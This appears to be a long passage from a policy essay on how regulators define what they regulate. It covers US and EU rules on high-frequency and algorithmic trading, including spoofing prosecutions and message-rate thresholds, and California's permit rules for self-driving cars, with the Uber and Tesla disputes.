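This method works well for research but would make a poor law. Its criteria do not include speed or technology, and Kirilenko and colleagues point out that its cutoffs are specific to their sample. The traders it sorted did not know the criteria, but a firm that did could avoid being classified as high-frequency by keeping a slightly larger position overnight. No firm could be sure in advance whether it would rank 16th or 17th. A rule limited to the 16 accounts would also have missed the mutual fund company, whose program started the crash.

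### Checks on orders, whoever sends them

Many of the rules that followed apply to every order or every large trader. The SEC proposed one of them, the market access rule, on the day it published the 2010 release, and adopted it that November. Only members of an exchange, mostly brokers, may send it orders, but some brokers had let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's name without any check, a practice known as naked access. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the customer past a credit limit, its price or size looks like a mistake, or it seems to duplicate another order. These checks apply whether a pension fund employee types the order by hand or a program sends thousands a minute.

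Such checks take time, which gave brokers a reason to loosen them. In a 2013 paper, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures such as the E-mini, quoted an industry working group's finding that the checks had become "a point of negotiation" between trading firms and the firms that guarantee their trades. Requiring every broker to run the checks removes much of the pressure to loosen them.

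In 2011 the SEC adopted a rule on large traders, meaning anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a month. A large trader must identify itself to the SEC and use an identification number, so that investigators can follow its trades across brokers. The rule covers slow pension funds as well as fast trading firms, but this over-inclusion does little harm because the main duty is to file a form. The same thresholds would be hard to defend if they triggered capital requirements.

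Price bands apply to everyone trading a share, not only to high-frequency traders. Under a plan the SEC approved in 2012, exchanges calculate each share's average price over the previous five minutes and set limits a fixed percentage above and below it. The limit for most large companies is 5%, so a share averaging $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. It halted trading four times in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic, rather than high-frequency trading, caused a panic.

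The bands can also disrupt trading. On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening, and the bands triggered more than 1,200 halts that day. Many of the halts were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders could not easily price a fund while some of its shares were not trading.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American broker and trading firm, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the market access rule. Before 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. That server still held an old, unused function, which the new software's signal switched on. As Knight tried to fill 212 customer orders, the server kept sending more orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

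The SEC's 2013 order concerned Knight's missing controls and did not depend on whether Knight was a high-frequency trader. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not linked the limit to anything that would stop orders. An internal system had also sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. The rule had required the right precaution before the accident, but regulators learned only after the loss that Knight had not taken it.

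### The ban on spoofing

Spoofing is placing orders that you intend to cancel, in order to mislead other traders. A trader who wants to buy cheaply posts a small order to buy just below the current price, then several very large orders to sell. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and someone fills the small order. The trader then cancels the large orders and repeats the trick in the other direction.

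Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The provision describes spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". It applies equally to orders placed by hand and orders placed by a program.

Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, was the first person convicted under the ban. Between August and October 2011 he made about $1.4 million using two programs that placed and cancelled large orders within fractions of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with fewer than 0.1% of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as a decoy. A Chicago jury convicted him in November 2015, and he received a three-year sentence.

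Coscia argued on appeal that the spoofing ban was too vague to be constitutional. SEC figures showed that honest traders also cancel most of their orders, and some use orders that cancel automatically if they do not trade at once. If cancelling is normal, he argued, nobody can tell from the statute which cancellations are crimes. The Seventh Circuit rejected this in 2017, holding that the statute defines the offence by the trader's intent when placing the order. An honest trader is willing to trade and cancels if something changes, while a spoofer never wants the order to trade. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

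The answer is convincing in principle, but intent is difficult for prosecutors to prove. They had good evidence against Coscia. They also won a guilty plea from Navinder Sarao, who had spoofed the E-mini market from his parents' house in London, including on the day of the Flash Crash. In 2019 they tried Jitesh Thakkar, a software developer who had written a trading program for Sarao. The judge acquitted him on one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case. A program that learned to spoof without anyone asking it to would be even harder to prosecute, because the ban applies only if someone intended to spoof.

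### The futures regulator looks for a definition

Unlike the SEC, the CFTC tried to define high-frequency trading, and Commissioner Scott O'Malia circulated a draft definition in November 2011. Trading firms in the Futures Industry Association (FIA), a trade body, replied that the draft's terms "high", "numerous" and "very-short" were arbitrary. They asked whether it matters if an automated trader enters a thousand orders a day or a million (FIA PTG, 2011). The firms proposed a category for anyone who connects an automated system directly to an exchange, which regulators could check in existing records. They had an interest in avoiding a label that invited special rules, but their alternative would have covered more firms.

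O'Malia set up a group of experts, which presented its draft definition in June 2012. The group defined high-frequency trading as automated trading that uses algorithms to make decisions on each transaction without human direction, technology to reduce delay, fast connections to markets, and high message rates. A message is an order, a quote or a cancellation. The group did not specify what rate counted as high. One member said the threshold would depend on the market, since a few small trades could count as heavy activity in a thinly traded contract.

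The draft definition soon met objections at the meeting (FIA, 2012). A small hedge fund feared it would qualify because it sent orders through an algorithmic tool, and a broker said many of the large investors it served would qualify for the same reason. Greg Wood, who presented the draft, replied that firms could more easily arrange their business to avoid a narrower definition. Richard Gorelick, of the trading firm RGM Advisers, compared trading strategies to the platypus, which can seem "sometimes a bird, sometimes a mammal". Dean Payton of CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, wanted to skip the definition and concentrate on the conduct regulators wished to prohibit. His exchange could already trace orders to individual accounts.

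The final version in October added ways to measure message rates, such as the number of cancellations per completed trade, but still set no threshold. In its 2013 paper the CFTC asked whether to adopt a formal definition, and considered applying risk controls to automated systems whatever their strategy. In *Testimony of Vincent McGonagle* (2014), the CFTC's head of market oversight told the Senate that just over half of those who answered opposed a definition. Some opponents said nobody could draw a clear line between automated and high-frequency trading, and others expected any definition to become obsolete.

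### Regulation Automated Trading

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Chairman Timothy Massad stressed that it did not define high-frequency trading. FIA's *Automated Trading* (2016) reports his estimate that unregistered traders with direct electronic access to exchanges did about 35% of futures trading. Regulation AT would have required those who traded their own money using algorithms to register. They and other algorithmic traders would have had to limit order sizes and message rates, test their software, and keep its source code available for inspection.

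The trigger still described a way of trading, and it was hard to tell which firms it included. The CFTC thought the proposal would cover about 420 firms, according to Katten's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal to Regulation AT*, but some commenters expected thousands. A year later the agency added a volume test, which a firm would meet if it traded an average of 20,000 contracts a day over six months. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) puts the new total at about 120 firms.

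A threshold based on average daily volume can miss a single large sale. The sale that started the Flash Crash was 75,000 contracts, or 600 a day when averaged over the roughly 125 trading days in six months, so it alone would not have brought the seller near the threshold. The 2016 version would have partly made up for this by also requiring checks on electronic orders from firms below the threshold.

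The source code provision provoked most of the anger. The 2015 version would have let CFTC staff inspect a firm's trading programs without a subpoena, and firms regarded those programs as their most valuable secrets. The 2016 version required a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners. WatersTechnology's *CFTC's Petal Walker says Dual Tracking Reg AT's Source Code Proposal* estimated that 90 to 95% of the regulation had at least a fair amount of support, while the source code provision drew universal criticism.

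In June 2020 the CFTC, under a new chairman, Heath Tarbert, withdrew Regulation AT by three votes to two. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects detailed lists of controls, access to source code without a subpoena, and compulsory registration for firms that hold no customers' money. Tarbert disputed the assumption that automated trading is riskier than other electronic trading, because people also cause disruption by typing the wrong number. He also said the proposal would have "frozen in time" the controls of 2015, although futures volumes had since risen by more than half.

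Commissioners Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz dissented. Behnam pointed to the autumn of 2019, when messages in one interest-rate futures market reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties in response, but Behnam thought compulsory limits on messages might have prevented the episode. Berkovitz conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but objected to discarding the rest.

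Regulation AT never took effect, so its failure is weak evidence of how well its category would have worked as trading changed. The dispute over source code and a change of leadership at the CFTC probably did more to defeat it than the choice of trigger. The CFTC's trouble deciding whom the rule should cover is better evidence about the category, since the agency had to revise its criteria for coverage within a year.

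### The Risk Principles

On the day of the withdrawal the CFTC proposed three short Risk Principles, which it adopted in December 2020. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions associated with electronic trading, must put every electronic order through risk controls, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The third requirement is triggered by an incident. The controls apply to every electronic order, so no one has to decide whether a trader is automated or fast. Exchanges choose their own methods, so long as they are "reasonably designed".

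Tarbert argued that exchanges understand the risks better than the regulator does and can update their controls as trading changes. Commissioner Brian Quintenz went further, saying market incentives already dealt with many, if not all, of the risks. The evidence that brokers competed by loosening checks counts against Quintenz's claim, though exchanges have more reason than brokers to protect the whole market.

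Behnam objected that the CFTC had not defined "market disruption" or explained what a reasonable design was. Exchanges were already doing everything the principles seemed to require, so the new text changed nothing for the moment but left the agency free to demand more after the next accident. Berkovitz noted that an existing CFTC rule required exchanges to have risk controls, in similarly general terms. Their complaint resembles the objection that deciding case by case is unfair, but it has less force here because the duty falls on a few large exchanges that deal with the CFTC constantly and can ask what it expects.

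### The dealer rule

The SEC returned to the question in February 2024. A securities dealer must register, keep a minimum amount of capital and report its trades. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a dealer as someone in the business of buying and selling securities for their own account, and excludes people who trade for themselves but not "as a part of a regular business". Some fast-trading firms had taken over much of the work of traditional dealers in government bonds without registering.

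The new rule defined "regular business" by behaviour. A firm was a dealer if it regularly offered to buy and sell the same security at or near the best prices, in a way other traders could act on. It was also a dealer if it earned its revenue mainly from the gap between buying and selling prices, or from exchanges' payments for posting offers. Firms with less than $50 million in assets were exempt. The SEC's 2022 draft had also included a numerical test, later dropped, that would have covered anyone trading $25 billion of government bonds a month in four of the previous six months.

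Associations of private investment funds and of cryptocurrency businesses sued in Texas to block the SEC's dealer rule. They argued that the law had long understood dealers to be firms that serve customers, while their members only trade. In November 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor agreed and struck down the rule nationwide, holding that it erased the statute's distinction between dealers and traders. The SEC appealed but dropped the appeal in February 2025 after a change of leadership, so no higher court ruled on the question.

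The definition described what the firms did quite accurately. It failed because the SEC had attached it to an old statutory term that was too narrow to cover them, not because technology had overtaken it. "Aircraft" did cover drones, because Congress had defined it very broadly, by function.

The SEC had more success with a narrower change in 2023, when it limited an old exemption that let some brokers avoid joining the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that supervises brokers. Membership now depends largely on whether a broker trades away from the exchanges it belongs to. This test brought in several high-frequency trading firms without naming them.

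American law in 2026 therefore has no general category of high-frequency trader. A high-frequency trading firm's orders go through a broker's checks and trade within price bands. The firm must identify itself as a large trader if it trades enough, and it can face prosecution if it spoofs.

### The American rules on the five tests

The market access rule has covered new kinds of trading best, because every order must pass its checks before reaching an exchange, whatever produced it. The SEC has not had to rewrite the rule's main requirements. The exchanges have repeatedly amended the price-band plan, mostly to adjust percentages, times and reopening procedures, but they have not had to reconsider which traders it covers.

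These rules are harder to avoid than the CFTC's definitions would have been. A large trader cannot stay below the threshold by splitting trades among accounts it controls, because the SEC adds them together. A spoofer can make its fake orders smaller or slower, but that makes them less effective. Under the 2012 working definition, a firm could have left the category by cancelling slightly fewer orders, with no benefit to anyone else.

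Courts upheld the spoofing ban against a direct constitutional challenge but rejected the SEC's dealer definition in the first case over it. This was in good part because Congress itself had defined spoofing, whereas the SEC was interpreting a word that Congress had defined 90 years earlier.

The conduct rules take effect at different speeds. Pre-trade checks and price bands can stop an order or a price fall within seconds, although the checks work only if each broker has installed them properly, which Knight had not. The spoofing ban is usually enforced much later. A jury convicted Coscia four years after he had stopped using the programs, and until then the ban deterred other traders only if they expected to be caught.

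## High-frequency trading in Europe, 2012–2026: a definition by message count

The CFTC's experts agreed that high-frequency traders send a lot of messages, but never agreed on a threshold. German regulators set one in 2013, and the European Union adopted a similar one in 2016.

### Germany's 75,000 messages

Until 2013 a firm in Germany that traded only its own money needed no licence, however fast it traded. *New rules for high-frequency trading* (Ortkemper, 2012), written for BaFin, the German financial regulator, set out the government's plan to change this. The High-frequency Trading Act took effect on 15 May 2013. Under the Act, a firm needed a licence if it used equipment meant to reduce delay, its program decided on orders without human intervention, and it sent messages at a high rate during the day.

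BaFin's guidance defined a high message rate as an average of at least 75,000 messages per trading day on one exchange over the previous 12 months. *Frequently asked questions (FAQs) relating to the Highfrequency Trading Act* (BaFin, 2014) counts each new order, successful change and successful cancellation as a message, but not a completed trade. An order that a firm posts, moves twice and withdraws therefore counts as four messages. BaFin presumed that a firm had the relevant equipment if its server was right beside the exchange's matching computer and used a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

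A firm could therefore check its own status, and had to apply for a licence as soon as it expected to exceed the threshold. A firm that exceeded it and then gave up high-frequency trading needed no licence. The capital requirement was a substantial burden for small firms, since applicants needed at least €730,000 in initial capital, according to WatersTechnology's *BaFin Moves Highlight EU HFT Regulatory Discrepancies*.

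It is hard to tell what the Act achieved. The Bundestag's *Hochfrequenzhandel in Deutschland* (2018) records the German government's answers to questions from members of parliament in August 2018. BaFin had granted no special licence for high-frequency trading since the Act began. The law treated the activity as a form of trading on a firm's own account, so BaFin kept no separate register, and firms already licensed for such trading needed no further licence. By then 121 firms had told BaFin that they used trading algorithms, but the government gave no figure when asked how many of them were high-frequency traders. The government never evaluated the Act, because EU rules had replaced it in January 2018.

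### Two ways to measure speed

Those rules came from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, which the EU adopted in 2014 and applied from January 2018. Its definition has nearly the same three parts as Germany's:

- infrastructure intended to reduce delay, including at least one of co-location, rented computers close to the exchange, or high-speed direct access to it;
- a system that starts, generates, routes or executes individual orders without human intervention;
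- "high message intraday rates", counting orders, quotes and cancellations.

Two of the parts describe equipment and automation, which nearly every modern trading firm has to some degree. Whether a firm counted as a high-frequency trader therefore depended mostly on its message rate, but the directive did not define a high rate. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, had to advise on how to define one.

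In May 2014 ESMA proposed two ways to identify high-frequency traders. The first combined fast infrastructure with a fixed threshold of two messages per second. Under the second, an exchange would calculate the median time that orders lasted before traders changed or cancelled them, and any firm whose median was shorter than the whole market's would count as high-frequency.

FIA's *Defining High Frequency Trading* (2014) reports that ESMA thought the fixed rate was easy to apply, but also easy to get round and in need of regular review. ESMA expected the comparison with the median order lifetime to keep up with technology by itself, because the median falls as everyone gets faster. Most firms that responded preferred the fixed rate, partly because it depended only on their own activity. Under the comparison, a firm whose orders typically last three seconds would be high-frequency on an exchange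 where the median is ten seconds, but not where it is one second. Its status could also change because its rivals had bought faster computers.

FIA (2015) lists further objections to the comparison. Someone always falls below the median, so even an exchange without algorithms would have "high-frequency" traders. Respondents also disputed that the method was hard to evade, since a firm could raise its median by adding longer-lasting orders.

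In December 2014 ESMA sent the European Commission three versions of the definition to choose from. The first set a threshold of two messages per second in any one instrument, such as a share. The second kept that test and added a threshold of four per second across all the instruments on an exchange. The third was a stricter comparison of order lifetimes, with the cutoff somewhere between the shortest 20% and the shortest 40%.

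### Two messages a second, or four

The European Commission chose a combination of two fixed rates. Under Article 19 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), a firm has a high message rate if it averages at least two messages per second in a single instrument on a trading venue, or at least four per second across all instruments there. Only messages about liquid (readily traded) instruments count. The firm must generally be trading for itself, and a broker that gives clients direct access excludes their messages from its total. On request, trading venues give firms a monthly estimate of their message rate, based on the previous 12 months.

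ESMA had equated two messages a second with 75,000 a day, which implies a trading day of nearly ten and a half hours. On a stock exchange open for eight and a half hours, or 30,600 seconds, the thresholds come to 61,200 messages a day in one share and 122,400 across the exchange. Three invented traders show how the thresholds work. All trade liquid shares with their own money, using automated systems placed beside the exchange's computer.

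| Trader | Messages per day | Average per second | High message rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes prices in one share all day | 70,000 | 2.3 | Yes, in one instrument |
| Quotes prices in 60 shares all day | 150,000 (2,500 in each) | 4.9 overall, 0.08 in each | Yes, across the exchange |
| Trades one share for 20 minutes a day, at 50 messages a second | 60,000 | 1.96 | No |

The trader that escapes the definition is the fastest of the three while it is active, and the most likely to strain an exchange's systems. Averaging over a year protects firms from being reclassified after one hectic week, but it also hides short bursts of messages. The first trader could also escape by sending 10,000 of its messages to another exchange where the same share trades.

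### 24% or 43%

While ESMA was preparing its advice, its economists tried to measure how much high-frequency trading there was. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) covered 100 shares from nine countries in May 2013. The data included about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, according to *Esma Struggles to Define HFT* (Flanagan, 2014).

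ESMA's 2014 report "High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets" used two methods to identify high-frequency trading. The first classified firms by their main business and counted all activity by specialist high-frequency firms. The second measured how quickly each firm changed or cancelled its orders in each share, so a firm could be high-frequency in one share and not in another.

| Share of the total | By main business | By lifetime of orders |
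|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Investment banks account for most of the difference. They made up 22 of the 43 percentage points of value traded under the second method and none under the first, because high-frequency trading is not their main business. Yet the fastest quarter of them changed or cancelled orders more quickly than the median specialist did, so the first method undercounts. The second method can overcount, because it can include a bank's slow client orders along with those of its fast desk. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treated 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound.

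This supports a behavioural definition over a list of specialist firms, because a list would have missed about half of the fast trading. It also shows how much depends on which behaviour the definition uses. The study found no clear pattern when it compared trading before and after the German Act took effect, but firms had until that November to apply for a licence, so an immediate change was unlikely.

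### What the 2021 review found

In 2018 and 2019, high-frequency trading made up around 60% of the value of EU share trading, according to figures that exchanges supplied for ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021). The earlier study used other methods, so comparing the two does not show how much high-frequency trading had grown.

In its review, ESMA asked whether a fixed number still made sense as faster execution blurred the line between high-frequency and other algorithmic trading. About half of the respondents, including exchanges, were broadly satisfied with the definition. Many others thought it covered too many firms. Some wanted higher thresholds, or measures of delay and bandwidth that regulators would recalibrate regularly, while others objected that a moving threshold would leave firms uncertain. A few wanted to count trading for clients too, arguing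 that a technology is no less risky when a firm uses it for someone else. ESMA found insufficient reason for a change and kept the threshold.

National regulators reported that nobody had needed authorisation solely because of using a high-frequency technique. MiFID II already required a licence from firms that traded for themselves as members of an exchange or through direct access to one, and firms that compete on microseconds almost always do one or the other. Crossing the message threshold adds a duty to keep detailed, time-sequenced records of every order, but most of the safeguards, such as testing and limits on orders, apply to all algorithmic trading at investment firms. The threshold has caused little trouble partly because crossing it changes few of a firm's obligations.

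ESMA also proposed to stop requiring a licence from firms merely because they had direct access. The threshold would then matter more, since a firm with such access might need a licence only if its message rate was high.

### Why "algorithm" still needed a definition

The safeguards apply to algorithmic trading, so the harder questions have been about that wider category. MiFID II defines it as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London entered a basket of shares wrongly, and prices plunged in the Nordic markets. ESMA and the national regulators then examined how firms check orders before sending them, and found that practices varied and were not always robust.

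In February 2026, eight years after the rules took effect, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explained that an algorithm is a set of computerised instructions that "autonomously determines one or more parameters of a trading order". ESMA worried that without a shared understanding of the term, firms would under-report their systems and skip the required tests, especially when they had bought software with algorithms embedded in it.

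Firms must test each trading strategy before using it, but the rules did not define where one strategy ends and the next begins. A firm could treat its trading in many instruments and exchanges as one strategy, and so test very little, or claim to have thousands of strategies. Supervisors also need to know which strategy caused a disturbance when several run at once. ESMA now describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and produces observable behaviour.

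Under the briefing, trading is still algorithmic if a program chooses the price and quantity and a person only approves the order. ESMA remarks that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so the category barely separates one firm from another. The law firm CMS objects in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many investment firms have no direct connection to an exchange, so ESMA's inference that most firms dealing for themselves are probably algorithmic traders may go too far.

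Under ESMA's briefing, firms must retest an algorithm after any modification that may alter its behaviour or risks, such as retraining a machine-learning component. Small recalibrations can also add up to a material change. The briefing is not binding, so national regulators may still differ.

### Charging for messages

A regulator can also charge for the behaviour and let firms decide how much of it to pay for. The German Act required exchanges to charge for excessive use of their systems, particularly disproportionate numbers of orders, changes and cancellations, and let them decide the details. In 2018 the government knew of no case in which BaFin had imposed such a fee on the few trading platforms it supervised, and had no information about what the exchanges had charged.

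France began taxing quick cancellations in August 2012. A firm trading with algorithms paid 0.01% of the value of orders that it cancelled or changed within half a second, but only on the portion above 80% of its orders. Italy followed in 2013 with a rate of 0.02% and a threshold of 60%. A trader could avoid either tax by waiting slightly longer than half a second. The French tax covered only firms operating in France, exempted market making (continuously offering to buy and sell), and raised almost no revenue. Its effect on trading is hard to isolate because on the same day France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in large French companies.

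Canada provides better evidence. In April 2012 the body that then supervised Canadian brokers began to charge them by their share of all messages instead of their trades. The fee was meant to pay for market surveillance and needed no definition of high-frequency trading. In *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2013), the economists Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan compared trading before and after the change. They found that message traffic fell by about 30% and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened by about 9%. If the gap had been one cent before the change, the cost of buying and then selling 1,000 shares would have risen from $10 to about $10.90.

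The fee reduced the number of messages, but message count was a poor proxy for harm. Many messages came from firms keeping their offers up to date, and those firms offered slightly worse prices once updating cost more.

### One category, several strategies

The Canadian result is relevant to a general criticism of Europe's approach. In *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Martins Pereira (2020) argues that EU law wrongly treats high-frequency trading as "a monolithic category" and imposes the same requirements on every firm in it, whatever its strategy. The SEC declined to define the activity in 2010 partly for that reason. Martins Pereira proposes dropping the category and applying the necessary rules on algorithmic trading to every firm that trades for itself with direct access to the market.

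In 2014, many firms asked ESMA to exempt market makers. ESMA refused because MiFID II aims to place controls on firms that use high-frequency trading, and market making is one of its most typical uses. Another, practical argument against the exemption is that a broken program can flood an exchange with orders whatever its owner intended, as Knight Capital's did.

Research by Germany's central bank partly supports each side. The members of parliament who questioned the government in 2018 quoted the bank's 2016 conclusion that no blanket judgement on high-frequency trading is appropriate, because the effects depend on the strategy and the state of the market. But the bank also found that traders who normally offer to buy and sell often withdraw when prices become volatile. A list of harmless strategies drawn up in calm markets would therefore include some that stop being helpful in a crisis.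 MiFID II addresses this with a separate conduct rule that requires algorithmic market makers to sign agreements with exchanges to keep quoting.

The reply justifies controls on fast systems better than it justifies the high-frequency trading category. Martins Pereira's proposal would keep those controls. Dropping the message count would probably change little, since hardly anyone needs a licence solely because of it.

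### The European threshold on the five tests

The message count has covered new versions of the technology without difficulty because it does not depend on how a program makes decisions. A neural network and a simple script both have a high message rate if they send three messages a second in one liquid share. The weakness of a fixed rate is that, as ordinary trading speeds up, it covers more firms that nobody in 2013 would have called high-frequency.

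Neither rate has changed since the Commission adopted them in 2016, while the definition of algorithmic trading has needed repeated guidance. The rates have stayed the same partly because crossing the threshold has limited consequences. If it had triggered heavy capital requirements, firms would have had much more reason to lobby against it, and to spread their messages across exchanges or trade in bursts to stay under it. The cancellation taxes, by contrast, gave firms a direct reason to adjust, and the half-second limit was easy to avoid.

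The threshold also has a firmer legal basis than the SEC's dealer rule, because EU lawmakers had defined the activity themselves and asked the Commission to fill in the details. Firms have had little reason to challenge the threshold in court, because being classified as a high-frequency trader has so little effect on them.

Licences and order checks both apply before any harm occurs, but the message count does little to direct them at the traders most likely to cause it. The trader behind the 2022 Nordic crash made a mistake with one basket of shares, and no limit on messages per second would have identified that trader in advance.

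## Self-driving car permits in California, 2012–2026: who needs one

Europe's message count has caused little trouble partly because few duties depend on it. California's definition of an autonomous car matters far more, because a company needs a permit to run one on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can take a permit only from a company that needed one, so its power to do so also depends on the definition. People often take the system for regulation by behaviour because the DMV watches how the cars drive and can take permits away.

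### The capability to drive unwatched

California's legislature passed its autonomous vehicle law in 2012. *Section 38750* of the California Vehicle Code (2019) defines "autonomous technology" as technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and an autonomous vehicle as any vehicle with that technology built in.

The statute then excludes driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, parking help, lane keeping, traffic-jam assistance and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. It also exempts similar systems that cannot drive the car, alone or in combination, without a person controlling or monitoring it.

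Like the autodialer definition, this one depends on what the equipment can do, but it does not require any particular component. A car can qualify with laser sensors and hand-written rules or with cameras and a neural network. The word "monitoring" is difficult to apply, because a car that drives 100 miles while an engineer watches looks the same whether or not it needed the engineer.

To make it clearer which cars need a permit, the DMV's rules use a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. SAE first published the scale in 2014.

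| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or steps in briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, within those conditions |
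| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

California requires a permit for cars with Level 3 automation or higher. A Level 2 car needs no permit, even if it turns corners and stops at traffic lights by itself, because its driver has to keep watching the road.

The levels describe how the manufacturer has divided the work between car and person, not how well the car drives. A Level 4 prototype that needs help every mile is therefore still classified above a Level 2 system that goes 1,000 miles without any. This suits a rule about testing, since unfinished machines most need watching, but it gives the manufacturer a large say in how its cars are classified.

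A 2021–2022 bill in the California Legislature wrote the automation levels into the statutory definition with the words "as may be revised", and *AB1777*, a 2024 bill, contained the same phrase. Under that wording, a private standards body could change who needs a California permit by editing its own document. The DMV's current rules avoid this problem by citing the April 2021 edition, at least until the reference has to be updated.

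### Three permits

The DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014, and rules for driverless testing and for deployment (offering the cars for public use) took effect on 2 April 2018. A test driver needs training, three years' driving experience and a nearly clean record. A driverless test car needs a communication link to a remote operator, and the company must give the police a plan for dealing with the car. Under the 2018 rules, a company could charge passengers only once it had a deployment permit, which required it to certify that its cars could obey the traffic laws.

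Few companies have moved beyond testing with a driver. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a committee paper, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received a permit to test without one. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

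### Uber's monitored cars

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, with an employee at each wheel. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous vehicles under the statute because they could not drive without someone monitoring them. It compared them to Teslas, whose owners needed no permit to use driver assistance.

The DMV answered that the Volvos contained autonomous technology and that the employee was in the car because Uber was testing that technology. A video from the first day shows one of the cars running a red light, but the state did not need to prove bad driving to act. On 21 December it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no permit, and got a California permit in March 2017.

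Uber had a fair point about the wording, but under its reading hardly any test car would have needed a permit. Companies put a person in a prototype because they do not yet trust it. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules, addresses the argument by stating that a monitoring person's presence "shall not affect" whether a car counts as an autonomous test vehicle. A marked-up draft from the California DMV (2026) shows that the previous rules said the same, but only about the manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees.

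A person at the wheel also does not guarantee safety. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee meant to be watching the road was looking away.

### Tesla's supervised cars

In October 2020 Tesla began letting some customers use a version of its "Full Self-Driving" software that could handle junctions and traffic lights on city streets. Its lawyers made much the same argument to the DMV as Uber had, saying the software was a Level 2 system because the driver had to supervise it constantly. The DMV agreed, but warned that a more capable version would need a permit. In January 2022, after videos of dangerous driving appeared and federal investigations began, the DMV said it was reconsidering, but it did not reclassify the cars.

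Uber was building a taxi that would eventually have no driver, while Tesla was selling a product whose instructions required one. But a pedestrian might not see much difference. Uber's employees had at least been hired to watch the road, whereas a Tesla customer needs only an ordinary driving licence. The best defence of the DMV's position is that the legislature had chosen to exempt driver assistance, and that the police can still ticket a Tesla driver and an injured person can still sue one.

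The DMV had more success challenging how Tesla marketed its cars. The agency licenses manufacturers and dealers, and state law forbids them to mislead buyers. In 2022 it began a case over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla had also advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension* (2026). After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state.

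The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing and avoid the sales suspension. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and now describes Full Self-Driving as "supervised". In February 2026 the DMV said these changes were enough, and Tesla kept its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

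This rule was about conduct, but the DMV still had to say what the cars were to show that the advertising was misleading. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* reported the DMV's position that Teslas could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not. The DMV won the marketing case with that position, but the same position supports Tesla's claim that it needs no permit.

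Private plaintiffs have found the advertising harder to challenge. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit decertified a class action because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

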